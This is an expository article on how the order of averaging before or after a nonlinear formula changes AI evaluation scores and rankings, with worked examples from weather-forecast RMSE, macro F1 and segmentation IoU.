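# Order of aggregation in AI evaluation metrics and the heterogeneity it hides

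## What it means to average before or after a nonlinear formula

In AI evaluation, the order of aggregation is whether an evaluator averages a set of results before or after applying a nonlinear formula to them. A formula is nonlinear when its graph is not a straight line; common examples are square roots, logarithms, absolute values and powers. Averaging ten squared errors and then taking the square root usually gives a different number from taking the square root of each and then averaging. The two calculations can even rank two models in opposite ways. The size of the difference depends on heterogeneity, the variation in performance between the units being combined, and a reader who has only one of the numbers cannot tell how much performance varied.

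### Levels of aggregation

The smallest unit is usually the attempt. Language models produce their output partly at random, so evaluators often let a model try the same task several times. Tasks fall into groups, such as school subjects or languages, and the groups make up a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators compare systems. Some leaderboards also average several benchmarks. Seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness of a training or evaluation run, add another level, because the same model trained with two different seeds will generally get different scores.

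Evaluators define these levels differently. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) divide evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, into scenarios such as retail or healthcare, task instances within a scenario, and repeated samples of each instance. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), which concerns programs that solve optimisation problems, averages over the seeds for each problem, then over the problems in a panel, then over the panels.

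An evaluator can apply a nonlinear formula between any two of these steps. *Averaging first* means pooling or averaging the raw results and then applying the formula once. *Transforming first* means applying the formula to each task, seed or group and then averaging the results. Both terms are relative to a level of aggregation. If an evaluator averages attempts into a success rate for each task, squares each rate and then averages the squares, they have averaged first over attempts but transformed first over tasks.

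The same choice exists in image segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an object. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, list three points at which a benchmark can combine its images: before the scoring formula, between that formula and the final summary, or at the end. Where the images are combined makes no difference if every later operation is linear, but it can change both scores and rankings if a later operation is a ratio or a maximum.

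### Jensen's inequality and the size of the gap

The direction of the difference follows from a result that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. It concerns convex functions, whose graphs bend upward, so that a straight line between two points of the graph never runs below it. Squares and exponentials are convex, and so is minus the logarithm. Concave functions bend the other way, as the square root and the logarithm do. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the results of n units, x̄ their average and f the formula. Then:

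- if f is convex, (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) ≥ f(x̄);
- if f is concave, (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) ≤ f(x̄).

In words, transforming first gives the higher number (or an equal one) when the formula is convex, and averaging first does so when it is concave. The same holds for weighted averages, provided both sides use the same weights. The Jensen gap is the left side minus the right side:

J = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) − f(x̄)

Biologists call this effect the "fallacy of the average". *Performance in a variable world* (Denny, 2019) illustrates it with a hypothetical animal whose metabolic rate is 4.8 watts per kilogram at a constant 26°C. If the animal's body temperature alternates between 21°C and 31°C, the average temperature is still 26°C but the average rate is lower, because the curve of rate against temperature is concave in that region. A swing between 16°C and 36°C lowers the average rate further. Near the coldest temperature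 the animal can survive, the curve is convex, so variation raises the average rate.

A short calculation gives the approximate size of the gap. Near the average, a smooth function is roughly

f(xᵢ) ≈ f(x̄) + f′(x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) + ½ f″(x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)²

where f′ is the slope and f″, the second derivative, measures the curvature. Averaging both sides over the units removes the slope term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

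J ≈ ½ f″(x̄) σ²

where σ² is the variance between the units, the average squared distance from x̄. A linear score has no curvature and therefore no gap. This is why the plain success rate causes no trouble: as Milletarì and Kundu note, when every task has the same number of attempts, averaging the tasks' success rates gives the same figure as averaging all the attempts together. Identical units have no variance and so no gap either, however curved the formula. In all other cases the gap grows with heterogeneity, and quickly, since doubling the spread of the units roughly quadruples it.

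The approximation is exact for the square, whose Jensen gap is the variance. For other formulas, Denny finds it reasonably accurate when the units cover a small part of the curve but sometimes badly wrong when they cover a large part, and recommends averaging the transformed values directly. That requires the results for each task, which can't be recovered from the published average. The absolute value needs separate treatment because it has a corner at zero and so no second derivative there. It is convex, so Jensen's inequality still applies, but there is a gap only when some units lie above zero and others below.

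Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, proved that the gap always lies between half the variance times the smallest second derivative on the range and half the variance times the largest. They also give tighter bounds of the same form. For a strictly convex function, *The grand picture behind Jensen's inequality* (2022) shows that the gap is zero only if all units are equal, and is largest when every unit is at one end of the range or the other, in the right proportion. For the square function on a range from 0 to 1, the maximum is one quarter, which a system reaches if it always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half.

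Some of the variation in any real set of results is noise. Two tasks on which an agent has the same chance of success can show different success rates after a handful of attempts, and this noise alone creates a gap between averaging before and after a nonlinear formula. More attempts per task shrink this part of the gap but not the part that comes from real differences between tasks.

### How a ranking reverses

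Take two models and two tasks, with squared errors as the raw results, so that lower is better.

| | Squared error, task 1 | Squared error, task 2 | Average of the roots (transform first) | Root of the average (average first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 1 | 8.41 | 1.95 | 2.17 |

Model B wins if the evaluator transforms first and loses if the evaluator averages first. Model A performs identically on both tasks, so its Jensen gap is zero. Model B has errors of 1 and 2.9, which give a score of 1.95 when transformed first and 2.17 when averaged first, so its gap is about −0.22. The variance approximation gives −0.17, which has the correct sign and about three quarters of the correct size. Liao and Berg's tighter bounds place the gap between −0.32 and −0.12.

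The general condition takes one line of algebra. Write S for a model's average-first score and T for its transform-first score, so that T = S + J. Then

T(A) − T(B) = [S(A) − S(B)] + [J(A) − J(B)]

The ranking reverses exactly when the difference between the models' Jensen gaps is larger than the difference between their average-first scores and has the opposite sign. Here the scores differ by −0.17 and the gaps by +0.22, so the net difference is +0.05, which puts B ahead. A small difference in heterogeneity can therefore reverse the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores, while a wide lead reverses only if one model is much more heterogeneous than the other.

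The square root is an increasing function, so taking it after averaging ranks the models in the same order as their raw averages. Taking it before averaging can change that order, but only if each model has the smaller error on at least one task. If A had the smaller error on every task, A would win in both columns.

Model rankings often change between subjects. In a comparison of open-weight language models on English questions, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs reversed their order between science and the category of art and sports. How evenly a single model performs also varies considerably between benchmarks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) divided 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into subdomains and tested 36 models on them. Their measure, HARMONY, is high when both the questions are spread evenly over the subdomains and the model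 scores close to its own average in all of them. After they pruned overrepresented questions, accuracy on the reading benchmark BoolQ stayed comparatively stable, while accuracy on the biomedical benchmark PubMedQA shifted substantially. HARMONY indicates whether an average is representative, but it does not measure the size of a Jensen gap, which depends on the variance of the scores.

Two sets of questions can have the same average score but quite different variances. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the differences between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, gives an example in which a set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about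 small tables and on questions about the validity of logical statements. On the table problems, the models were more consistent within each question but varied more from one question to the next. Applying a curved formula to each question's score before averaging would therefore give different results for the two sets, and the difference from applying it after averaging would be larger for the table problems.

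### Order is not the same as weighting

Many published comparisons change the weights along with the order. A macro average gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. A micro average pools all items, so large groups count for more. Suppose that one group has 900 items with an average squared error of 1 and another has 100 items with an average of 9. Applying the root either to each group or to the combined average gives four possible scores:

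| | Equal weight per group (macro) | Equal weight per item (micro) |
|---|---|---|
| Root of each group, then average | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Average of the groups, then root | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Within each column the weights are fixed, and averaging first gives the higher number by Jensen's inequality because the formula is concave. Going from the macro average of the roots (2.00) to the root of the pooled error (1.34) changes both the weights and the order of calculation. The score drops because of the weights, and changing the order alone would have raised it. An evaluator who compared only these two numbers would see a lower score from averaging first and might blame the order.

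Weights can reverse a ranking even without a nonlinear formula. The best-known case is Simpson's paradox, which the British statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951 and, according to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), did not regard as a paradox. *Location-Robust Cost-Preserving Blended Pricing for Multi-Campus AI Data Centers* (2025) gives a pricing example. Product A costs 10 at an expensive site and 4 at a cheap one, while product B costs 12 and 6, so A is cheaper at both. But 90 of the 100 units of A are at the expensive site and 90 of the 100 units of B are at the cheap one, so the average price is 9.4 for A and 6.6 for B.

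The reversal can occur only when the two products have different weights, as *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out. It therefore cannot occur between two models that attempt the same tasks under the same weighting rule, but it can occur between models with different mixes of tasks.

A milder effect remains even on identical tasks. If each model leads in some groups, changing the group weights can change the overall winner, even when both models get the same weights. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) found this when testing methods for finding the right skill for an AI agent. It kept the predictions fixed and varied the weight of one type of query. RRF led when that type had zero weight, and BGE reranking led when its weight was half or more.

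Changing the weights in an average often changes the margins between models but not their order. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and scored each model by the share of questions it got right at least once in three tries. GPT-6-Astra led Qwen-3.8-Max by 1.7 points with equal weight per question, by 4.8 points with equal weight for each of seven categories, and by 2.3 points with equal weight for each of 21 subcategories. Qwen is better than GPT at reading text in images, a category that makes up about 46% of the questions but only a seventh of the category average. All eight models kept the same order under all three weightings. *GENEB* (2026) likewise found a rank correlation of 0.988 between micro and macro averages among 40 models of genetic sequences, where 1 would mean an identical order.

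Two averages sometimes agree less closely. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) scored how strongly eight language models expressed each of ten human values, using two averages of the logarithms of the probabilities the models gave to certain responses. Both take the logarithm of each probability before averaging, so they differ only in their weights. The correlation between the value rankings they produced ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the models.

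### Why neither order is wrong in itself

A score estimates some property of the system. Statisticians call that property the estimand, but a plainer name is the target quantity. The two orders of averaging have different target quantities. If a user will face one of the two tasks above, picked at random, and will lose money in proportion to the size of the error, the average of the roots is the right guide, and model B is the better choice. If the loss instead grows with the square of the error, so that one large miss costs more than several small ones, the average squared error is the right guide, and model A is the better choice. Taking the root of that average doesn't change the ranking. Both calculations are correct, and which loss the user will bear cannot be determined from the data alone.

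*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) similarly observes that when an evaluator can compute a metric either case by case or on the total, sometimes the aggregate is the sensible basis for a decision and sometimes the individual case is. The optimisation study with nested averages defends equal weight per panel as appropriate to its own design, but calls it "not universally preferable". It asks evaluators to state the weighting rule before they interpret a ranking, and they should state the order of calculation then too.

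The target also includes the tasks that a score is supposed to cover. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. More attempts at the same tasks can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as desired, but they cannot remove the uncertainty about tasks that were never run.

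Choosing a target does not guarantee a clear winner. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, considers two agents that solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a difference of two tasks. That comparison weights every task equally. Giving each code repository equal weight measures something different from the same runs. For any such pair, Huang calculates how much weight would have to move between repositories before the leader lost its lead. If the leader is ahead in every repository, no shift is enough. Among the 45 pairs in the top ten, Huang found five stable results and one that depended on the choice of target. Huang could not name a winner in the other 39 because the difference was too uncertain or smaller than the required two-point margin.

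## Root-mean-square error in AI weather forecasting

Root-mean-square error (RMSE), the standard accuracy score for AI weather models, is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and the actual weather. It has the same unit as the forecast, such as degrees for temperature. The main benchmark for these models, WeatherBench, has changed its order of calculation. The first version, from 2020, took the root for each forecast and then averaged over dates, while WeatherBench 2, from 2023, averages over dates before taking the root. The two methods give scores that differ by less than 2% on average, but both combine all parts of the globe into one number.

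### Scoring a year of forecasts

An AI weather model takes an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours or days later. This interval is called the lead time. Evaluators usually compare the predictions with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate score for each combination of variable, altitude and lead time. It uses forecasts that start at midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020, or 732 start times. The grid has about 29,000 cells, so a single score can combine some 21 million squared errors. It weights each squared error by the cell's area, because cells are smaller near the poles.

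Let eₜᵢ be the error in cell i of the forecast that starts at time t, and wᵢ the weight of the cell, scaled so that the weights average 1. With N cells, the error of one forecast over the whole globe is

rₜ = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ eₜᵢ² ]

For D forecasts, the two scores are:

- transform first (WeatherBench 1): T = (1/D) Σₜ rₜ
- average first (WeatherBench 2): S = √[ (1/D) Σₜ rₜ² ]

Both formulas average over the cells before taking the square root and differ only in how they combine dates. The square root is concave, so S is at least as large as T.

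Rasp and colleagues note that the World Meteorological Organization and ECMWF define the error as S. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, came out before the switch. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *GraphCast*. They used T, explaining that they were following WeatherBench, and printed S beside it as the usual definition in many other contexts. However, they used S to break the error down by location, latitude and elevation. As a result, nobody can recover GraphCast's global score from its error map. Squaring the values on the map, averaging them by area and taking the root gives S, but the global score is T.

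Both orders stayed in use after 2023. In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) used GraphCast's method to score forecasts of a heatwave. WeatherBench still averages the squared errors before taking the square root. The WeatherBench 2 benchmark remains active and now runs on newer evaluation software, according to that software's documentation, Google Research's *WeatherBench-X*. Google's *Source code for weatherbenchX.metrics.base* (2025) defines RMSE as the square root of the mean of the squared errors, and the user chooses the weights and any regional breakdown separately.

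WeatherBench 2 uses a different order for anomaly correlation than for root-mean-square error. Anomaly correlation measures how well forecast departures from normal weather match the real ones. Rasp and colleagues transform first, calculating a correlation for each date and then averaging over dates.

### The link between the two scores

The exact relation between S and T follows from the definition of the variance. Let s² be the variance of the per-date errors rₜ. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

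s² = S² − T²

Moving T² to the other side and dividing by it gives

S = T √(1 + c²), where c = s/T

Here c is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the per-date error divided by its average. The relation is exact if every date has the same total weight. For small c, the two scores differ by about c²/2.

Rasp and colleagues compared the two versions and found an absolute difference of less than 2% on average. If √(1 + c²) = 1.02, then c ≈ 0.2, which is the coefficient for a model whose global error alternates between 20% below and 20% above its average. A 2% difference is therefore compatible with a fair amount of variation from one forecast to the next, because the difference depends on the square of c. It would be only 0.5% for c = 0.1, and 7.7% for c = 0.4.

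The 2% gap is an average over several global comparisons, and it may well be larger for some variables or lead times. In a small region, good and bad predictions have fewer places over which to balance out, so the error varies more between dates. In the limiting case of a single grid cell, rₜ is the absolute error, T is the mean absolute error, and S is the ordinary RMSE. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, S is √(π/2) times T, or about 25% larger, and c is about 0.76.

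### When the order could change a ranking

A uniform 2% increase would not reorder anything. As in the two-task example of the previous section, a reversal requires the models to differ in how much their errors vary. Suppose model A has the lower transform-first error by a fraction m, so that T(A) = (1 − m) T(B). Model B has the lower average-first error if

1 + c(A)² > (1 + c(B)²) / (1 − m)²

When the coefficients and the margin are all small, c(A)² has to exceed c(B)² by roughly 2m.

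Lam and colleagues compared forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which is about 5.5 km up and tracks large-scale weather patterns. GraphCast's error was around 7% to 14% lower than that of HRES, then ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. GraphCast also had lower error than Pangu-Weather, another AI model, in 250 of 252 comparisons. The two exceptions were forecasts of the same height at lead times of 6 and 12 hours, where GraphCast's error was 1.7% higher. The table shows how variable the leader's error would have to be for the order of averaging to reverse each result, assuming that the published margins are transform-first and the runner-up has a coefficient of 0.2.

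| Leader | Runner-up | Margin | Coefficient the leader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | 1.7% | 0.28 |
| GraphCast | HRES | 7% | 0.45 |
| GraphCast | HRES | 14% | 0.64 |

The last two rows are implausible because all the models face the same weather, and hard-to-predict conditions tend to raise all their errors together. Pasche and colleagues saw this around the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, where every model's largest errors clustered on particular days, regardless of when the forecast had started. A reversal at a margin of 1.7% is possible but would need one model to be noticeably less consistent than the other. At 0.5%, a coefficient of 0.23 against 0.20 would be enough for a reversal.

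Margins that small are open to doubt for other reasons too. Consecutive forecasts tend to have similar errors, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. In their tests against HRES, Lam and colleagues estimated that about 730 forecasts were worth between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the variable and lead time. The measured error also depends on the starting hour. ERA5's estimates for midnight and noon draw on observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Rasp and colleagues report that the choice of starting hour changed GraphCast's error by up to 5%, more than the typical effect of the order of averaging.

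These margins are for the first generation of strong AI weather models. The WeatherBench site now also covers newer systems such as GenCast, Aurora and WeatherMesh 4. Google Research declines to name a best model in the site's *FAQ* because, it says, no single metric suits every use.

Transforming first is statistically more convenient, because T is a plain average of per-forecast errors and an evaluator can test the difference between two models date by date, as Lam and colleagues did. Apart from convenience, the choice depends on whether harm grows in proportion to the error (T) or with its square (S), as in the two-task example.

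### Differences between places

The coefficient c measures variation between dates only. If a model's temperature error is always 1 degree over one half of the globe and 3 degrees over the other, every forecast has a global error of √5, about 2.24 degrees. The global error doesn't vary between dates, so T and S are both 2.24, as they would be for a model with an error of 2.24 degrees everywhere.

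Masi and Balestriero (2025) used the software package SAFE (Stratified Assessments of Forecasts over Earth) to measure how large such differences are in practice. SAFE assigns each grid cell to a territory (usually a country), one of 23 world regions, one of four World Bank income groups, and either land or water. A cell that crosses a border counts once for each territory it touches, so small countries do not disappear from the results.

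The study covered six AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, NeuralGCM, Spherical CNN and an early model by Ryan Keisler. Masi and Balestriero took the models' forecasts for 2020 from WeatherBench 2 and calculated the RMSE for each group of cells at lead times from 12 hours to 10 days. They then subtracted the smallest group RMSE from the largest. The table gives this difference in kelvin (one kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius) for temperature at about 1.5 km altitude.

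| Grouping | GraphCast, 12 hours | GraphCast, 3 days | GraphCast, 10 days | FuXi, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 territories | 0.53 | 1.07 | 4.51 | 3.91 |
| 23 world regions | 0.25 | 0.56 | 4.08 | 3.53 |
| 4 income groups | 0.06 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 1.60 |
| Land and water | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The gap between the best and worst group tends to grow with the number of groups. Masi and Balestriero therefore repeated the analysis without outliers for every grouping except land and water, and found similar curves with slightly smaller gaps. NeuralGCM generally had the most even performance at short lead times, and FuXi did from about a week onwards.

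In forecasts 12 hours ahead, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries, with one near-tie. From 48 hours ahead, every model's error increased with national income, for both temperature and the 500-hectopascal pressure variable. Masi and Balestriero describe this as a bias against high-income countries and leave its causes to future work. Geography may explain much of it, because many low-income countries are in the tropics, where temperature and pressure change less from day to day than in the middle latitudes. Even a poor forecast there can have a small error in kelvin. Comparing each model with a simple forecast of normal weather for each place would help separate the model's skill from the difficulty of its task.

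A difference between groups can change sign as lead time increases. GraphCast at first predicted temperature better over land than over water, but the gap was almost zero at seven days. By nine days, every model except Pangu-Weather was worse over land.

Masi and Balestriero do not make clear which order they used within each group. They define RMSE in general as one root over all the errors, but describe their own score as an RMSE averaged over start times. The order would hardly matter for the globe, but for a territory of a few grid cells it could change the error by far more than 2%, and could also change the gaps in the table.

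WeatherBench's own regional scores are coarser. The site uses 12 regions bounded by lines of latitude and longitude, following ECMWF's scorecards. Europe, North America and East Asia each have their own region, but Africa and South America do not.

### Errors in extreme events

Extreme weather combines both kinds of variation, since it affects a small area for a short time. In late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest reached 49.6°C, 4.6 degrees above Canada's previous record, and more than 1,400 people died. Pasche and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, FourCastNet, on the three hottest days, using early summer 2022 as a baseline.

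During the heatwave, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at lead times up to 6.5 days, whereas in the baseline period it had larger ones. Beyond a week, all the models had much larger errors than in the baseline period. The error of HRES reached twice its usual size, and the errors of the AI models reached three times theirs or more. Pasche and colleagues advise caution about the exact figures because three days are a small sample. They suggest that the AI models may have extrapolated poorly beyond the weather in their training data. At the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had errors similar to those of HRES, so their disadvantage was clear only over the wider region.

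A rough calculation shows how little a regional error can affect a global score. The region in the study covers about 0.045% of the Earth's surface. If a model normally has the same error everywhere, but its error in this region triples for three days during a deadly heatwave, its global mean squared error rises by about 0.36% on those days. Its annual global RMSE rises by about 0.0015%, whichever order of aggregation is used. When the region is scored alone, the same three days raise the annual error by 1.6% if the square root is taken for each day before averaging, and by 3.2% if the squared errors are averaged first. The order matters at this scale, but even the larger increase is small compared with the tripling of the error during the heatwave.

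RMSE can also favor forecasts that blur sharp local events. A model that predicts a storm slightly too far east is penalized twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the model placed it. The average of the 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, has a lower RMSE than HRES at longer lead times, even though Rasp and colleagues do not consider it a realistic forecast. Both orders of aggregation have this problem because both square the error in each cell before averaging.

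The AI models did poorly in the heatwave, but not in every extreme event. Pasche and colleagues found that the models predicted the combined cold and wind of the February 2021 North American winter storm substantially better than HRES did. In the humid heatwave that hit South Asia in April 2023, the models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh.

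## F1 and overlap scores averaged over classes and images

F1 is a standard score for AI systems that sort items into classes, such as messages into spam and not spam. Evaluators often report a single "macro F1", which gives every class equal weight, but they calculate it in two different ways. One formula calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then calculates F1 from those averages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two results can differ by almost 0.5. Similarly, in image segmentation, evaluators can score each image separately and average the scores, or pool the pixels of the whole dataset and calculate one score.

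### Precision, recall and the two macro F1 formulas

For a given class, precision is the share of the items assigned to the class that really belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging to the class that the system found. A spam filter that flags a single message, correctly, has a precision of 1 and a very low recall. If it flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision is low. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

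F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the items correctly assigned to the class (true positives), FP the items wrongly assigned to it (false positives) and FN the items missed (false negatives). The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.51 but F1 is 0.04.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compared the two formulas and gave them separate names. For n classes with average precision P̄ and average recall R̄, they are:

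- averaged F1 (transform first): T = (1/n) Σᵢ 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)
- F1 of averages (average first): S = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

The harmonic mean is concave in precision and recall together, so by Jensen's inequality S, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall over classes, is never below T, the average of the per-class F1 scores. The gap can be large. Suppose class a has 100 items and class b has 10,100, and a system labels 100 items of class b correctly but puts everything else in class a. Then S is about 0.50 and T is about 0.02.

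| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class a | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Class b | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.02 |

The averaged F1 is 0.02, and the F1 of averages is 0.505. The system is right about 2% of the time.

Opitz and Burst proved that this is nearly the worst case. They wrote the gap as a sum over all pairs of classes:

S − T = [1 / (n Σᵢ(Pᵢ + Rᵢ))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (PᵢRⱼ − PⱼRᵢ)² / [(Pᵢ + Rᵢ)(Pⱼ + Rⱼ)]

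They then showed that the gap is largest when every class is at one of two extremes, (P, R) = (1, 0) or (0, 1), in the right proportion. Every F1 is then zero, so T = 0. If r of the n classes are at one extreme and the rest at the other, S = 2r(n − r)/n². This is largest when the classes are split as evenly as possible, which gives 0.5 for an even number of classes and 0.5 − 1/(2n²) for an odd number, or about 0.44 for three classes. Real results can come arbitrarily close to these limits but can't reach them.

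The two formulas agree exactly when precision equals recall in every class. They agree only if every term in the same expression is zero, which requires all classes to have the same ratio of precision to recall. That ratio has to be 1, because a system that assigns each item to one class can assign too few items to some classes only by assigning too many to others.

A system can meet that condition and still perform very unevenly across classes. If precision and recall are both 0.9 in one class and both 0.1 in another, both formulas give 0.5. The gap between the formulas reflects differences in the balance of precision and recall from class to class, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the system does equally well on all of them.

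### Which systems gain from the F1 of averages

The F1 of averages gives higher scores than the averaged F1 to systems that overuse some classes and neglect others. In an example by Opitz and Burst, adding a bias towards one class raised the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

Unbalanced data can produce the same effect without any bias in the system. If 95% of items belong to one of two classes and a system guesses by tossing a coin, its recall is 0.5 in both classes, but its precision is 0.95 in one and 0.05 in the other. The F1 of averages is 0.50 and the averaged F1 is about 0.37. Opitz and Burst simulated 1,000 such datasets and found a typical difference of 0.13 between the two scores and a rank correlation of 0.69. In simulations with balanced classes, the difference was at most 0.008 for four classes and 0.017 for thirteen.

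They recommended using the averaged F1, or at least saying which formula was used. The later *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) was more neutral and compared the formulas on five properties. Both formulas respond sensibly to an added correct answer or error, and both responses depend on which class it falls in. Only the averaged F1 is an average of separate class scores, since the F1 of averages multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every other class. The F1 of averages has the cleaner baseline, because with n classes any system that guesses at random scores 1/n, whatever its guessing rates. With the averaged F1, 1/n is the highest score random guessing can get, and a system reaches it only by guessing each class as often as it occurs.

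Neither F1 formula has the fifth property, that a score should stay the same when class frequencies change but the system treats each class as before. Giving each class equal weight is therefore not enough to remove the influence of class size. Average recall has all five properties, and either F1 formula gains the fifth if the evaluator first rescales the results so that all classes are equally common.

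Opitz also recalculated the scores in a 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. It was part of SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing. Two pairs among the top eight systems change places:

| System | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages | Recall, worst and best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.4 | 66.8 | 51.2 and 82.9 |
| E | 66.0 | 66.1 | 64.0 and 69.8 |
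| G | 63.4 | 64.2 | 53.9 and 77.4 |
| H | 63.7 | 63.8 | 63.6 and 65.3 |

E and H perform evenly across the three classes and gain only 0.1 points from averaging first. A gains 1.4 and G gains 0.8, which is enough to overtake E and H. The organisers had ranked the systems by average recall, which put A joint first and E fifth. The margins between these systems are all below one point, so the choice of formula changed the order of systems with close scores but would not have given a poor system a high rank.

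### Stating the formula

Competition organisers have often not stated which version of macro F1 they used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers for SemEval classification tasks over about five years and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. Macro F1 was the most common metric, and it was sometimes impossible to tell which version the organisers meant. One team in 2023 reported that it had trained and tuned its system without knowing that the organisers used the F1 of averages.

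*SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), a more recent paper on a contest to detect food hazards in text, gives the averaged F1 in full. So does *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026), on flaws in silicon wafers. The wafer paper also warns that its macro F1 for defects differs from the average of the eight defect scores in its main table, because the table covers all wafers while the macro F1 covers only those with a labelled defect.

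If a paper also gives macro precision and macro recall, readers can often identify which formula it used for macro F1, because the F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of those two numbers. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, has an example with a macro precision of 80.1%, a macro recall of 74.4% and a macro F1 of 75.7%. The harmonic mean of the first two is 77.1%, so the macro F1 must be the average of the classes' F1 scores. The pooled F1 is 80.0%, which equals the accuracy, as it always does when every item has one true class and one predicted class. All three F1 values look respectable, although the system finds only half the items in one class.

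### Overlap in image segmentation

The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region divided by the number in either:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Overlap scores are computed from counts of pixels. Medical researchers often use the Dice score, which is F1 applied to pixels, instead of intersection over union (IoU). For a single region, Dice equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank individual predictions in the same order.

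Let Iᵢ be the intersection in image i, Uᵢ the union and qᵢ = Iᵢ/Uᵢ the IoU. For N images, the two orders are:

- average first, by pooling the pixels: S = Σᵢ Iᵢ / Σᵢ Uᵢ
- transform first, by scoring each image: T = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ

Jensen's inequality gives no general direction here, because a ratio of two varying quantities is neither convex nor concave. But Iᵢ = Uᵢqᵢ, so the pooled score is an average of the image scores with weights proportional to the unions. Subtracting T gives

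S − T = Cov(U, q) / Ū

where Ū is the average union and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when larger regions tend to have higher scores. In the earlier examples, an evaluator could change the order while keeping the weights fixed. With pooled overlap, changing the order is the same as changing the weights.

Suppose one image contains a bus and another a distant pedestrian. The model's region for the bus shares 9,000 pixels with the true region, out of 10,000 in their union, and the model misses all 100 of the pedestrian's pixels. Averaging the two image scores gives 0.45, but pooling the pixels from both images before computing the score gives 0.89.

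Both versions are commonly used to evaluate models that segment whatever a written request describes. Researchers call the pooled score cumulative IoU (cIoU) and the average over images generalized IoU (gIoU). *Reasoning Segmentation for Images and Videos* (2025), a survey, lists cIoU as very common and notes that it favors large objects. *DSRS* (2026), on driving scenes, gives both formulas and the same warning. *On the Capabilities and Limitations of Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Cloud Segmentation* (2026) explains that cIoU gives more weight to images with larger clouds. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses gIoU as its main score because parts of objects, such as a dog's ear, are usually small.

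### Scoring by dataset, image or object

Pooling became the norm after 2008, when the PASCAL VOC competition adopted it in place of average pixel accuracy, which did not penalise models for marking too many pixels. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, proposed reporting finer scores alongside it. They defined four versions for datasets with several classes:

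- by dataset: pool the pixels of each class over all images, calculate IoU, then average over classes;
- by image: calculate IoU for each class in each image, average over the classes in an image, then over images;
- by image within class: use the same IoU scores, but average over images for each class first, then over classes;
- by object: calculate IoU for each separate object, average over the objects of a class, then over classes.

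The two image-based versions differ because most images do not contain every class. Averaging within each image first gives more weight to classes that appear in many images. The object version needs an approximation, since a wrongly marked pixel does not belong to any particular object. Wang and colleagues divide these pixels among the objects of the class in proportion to each object's size.

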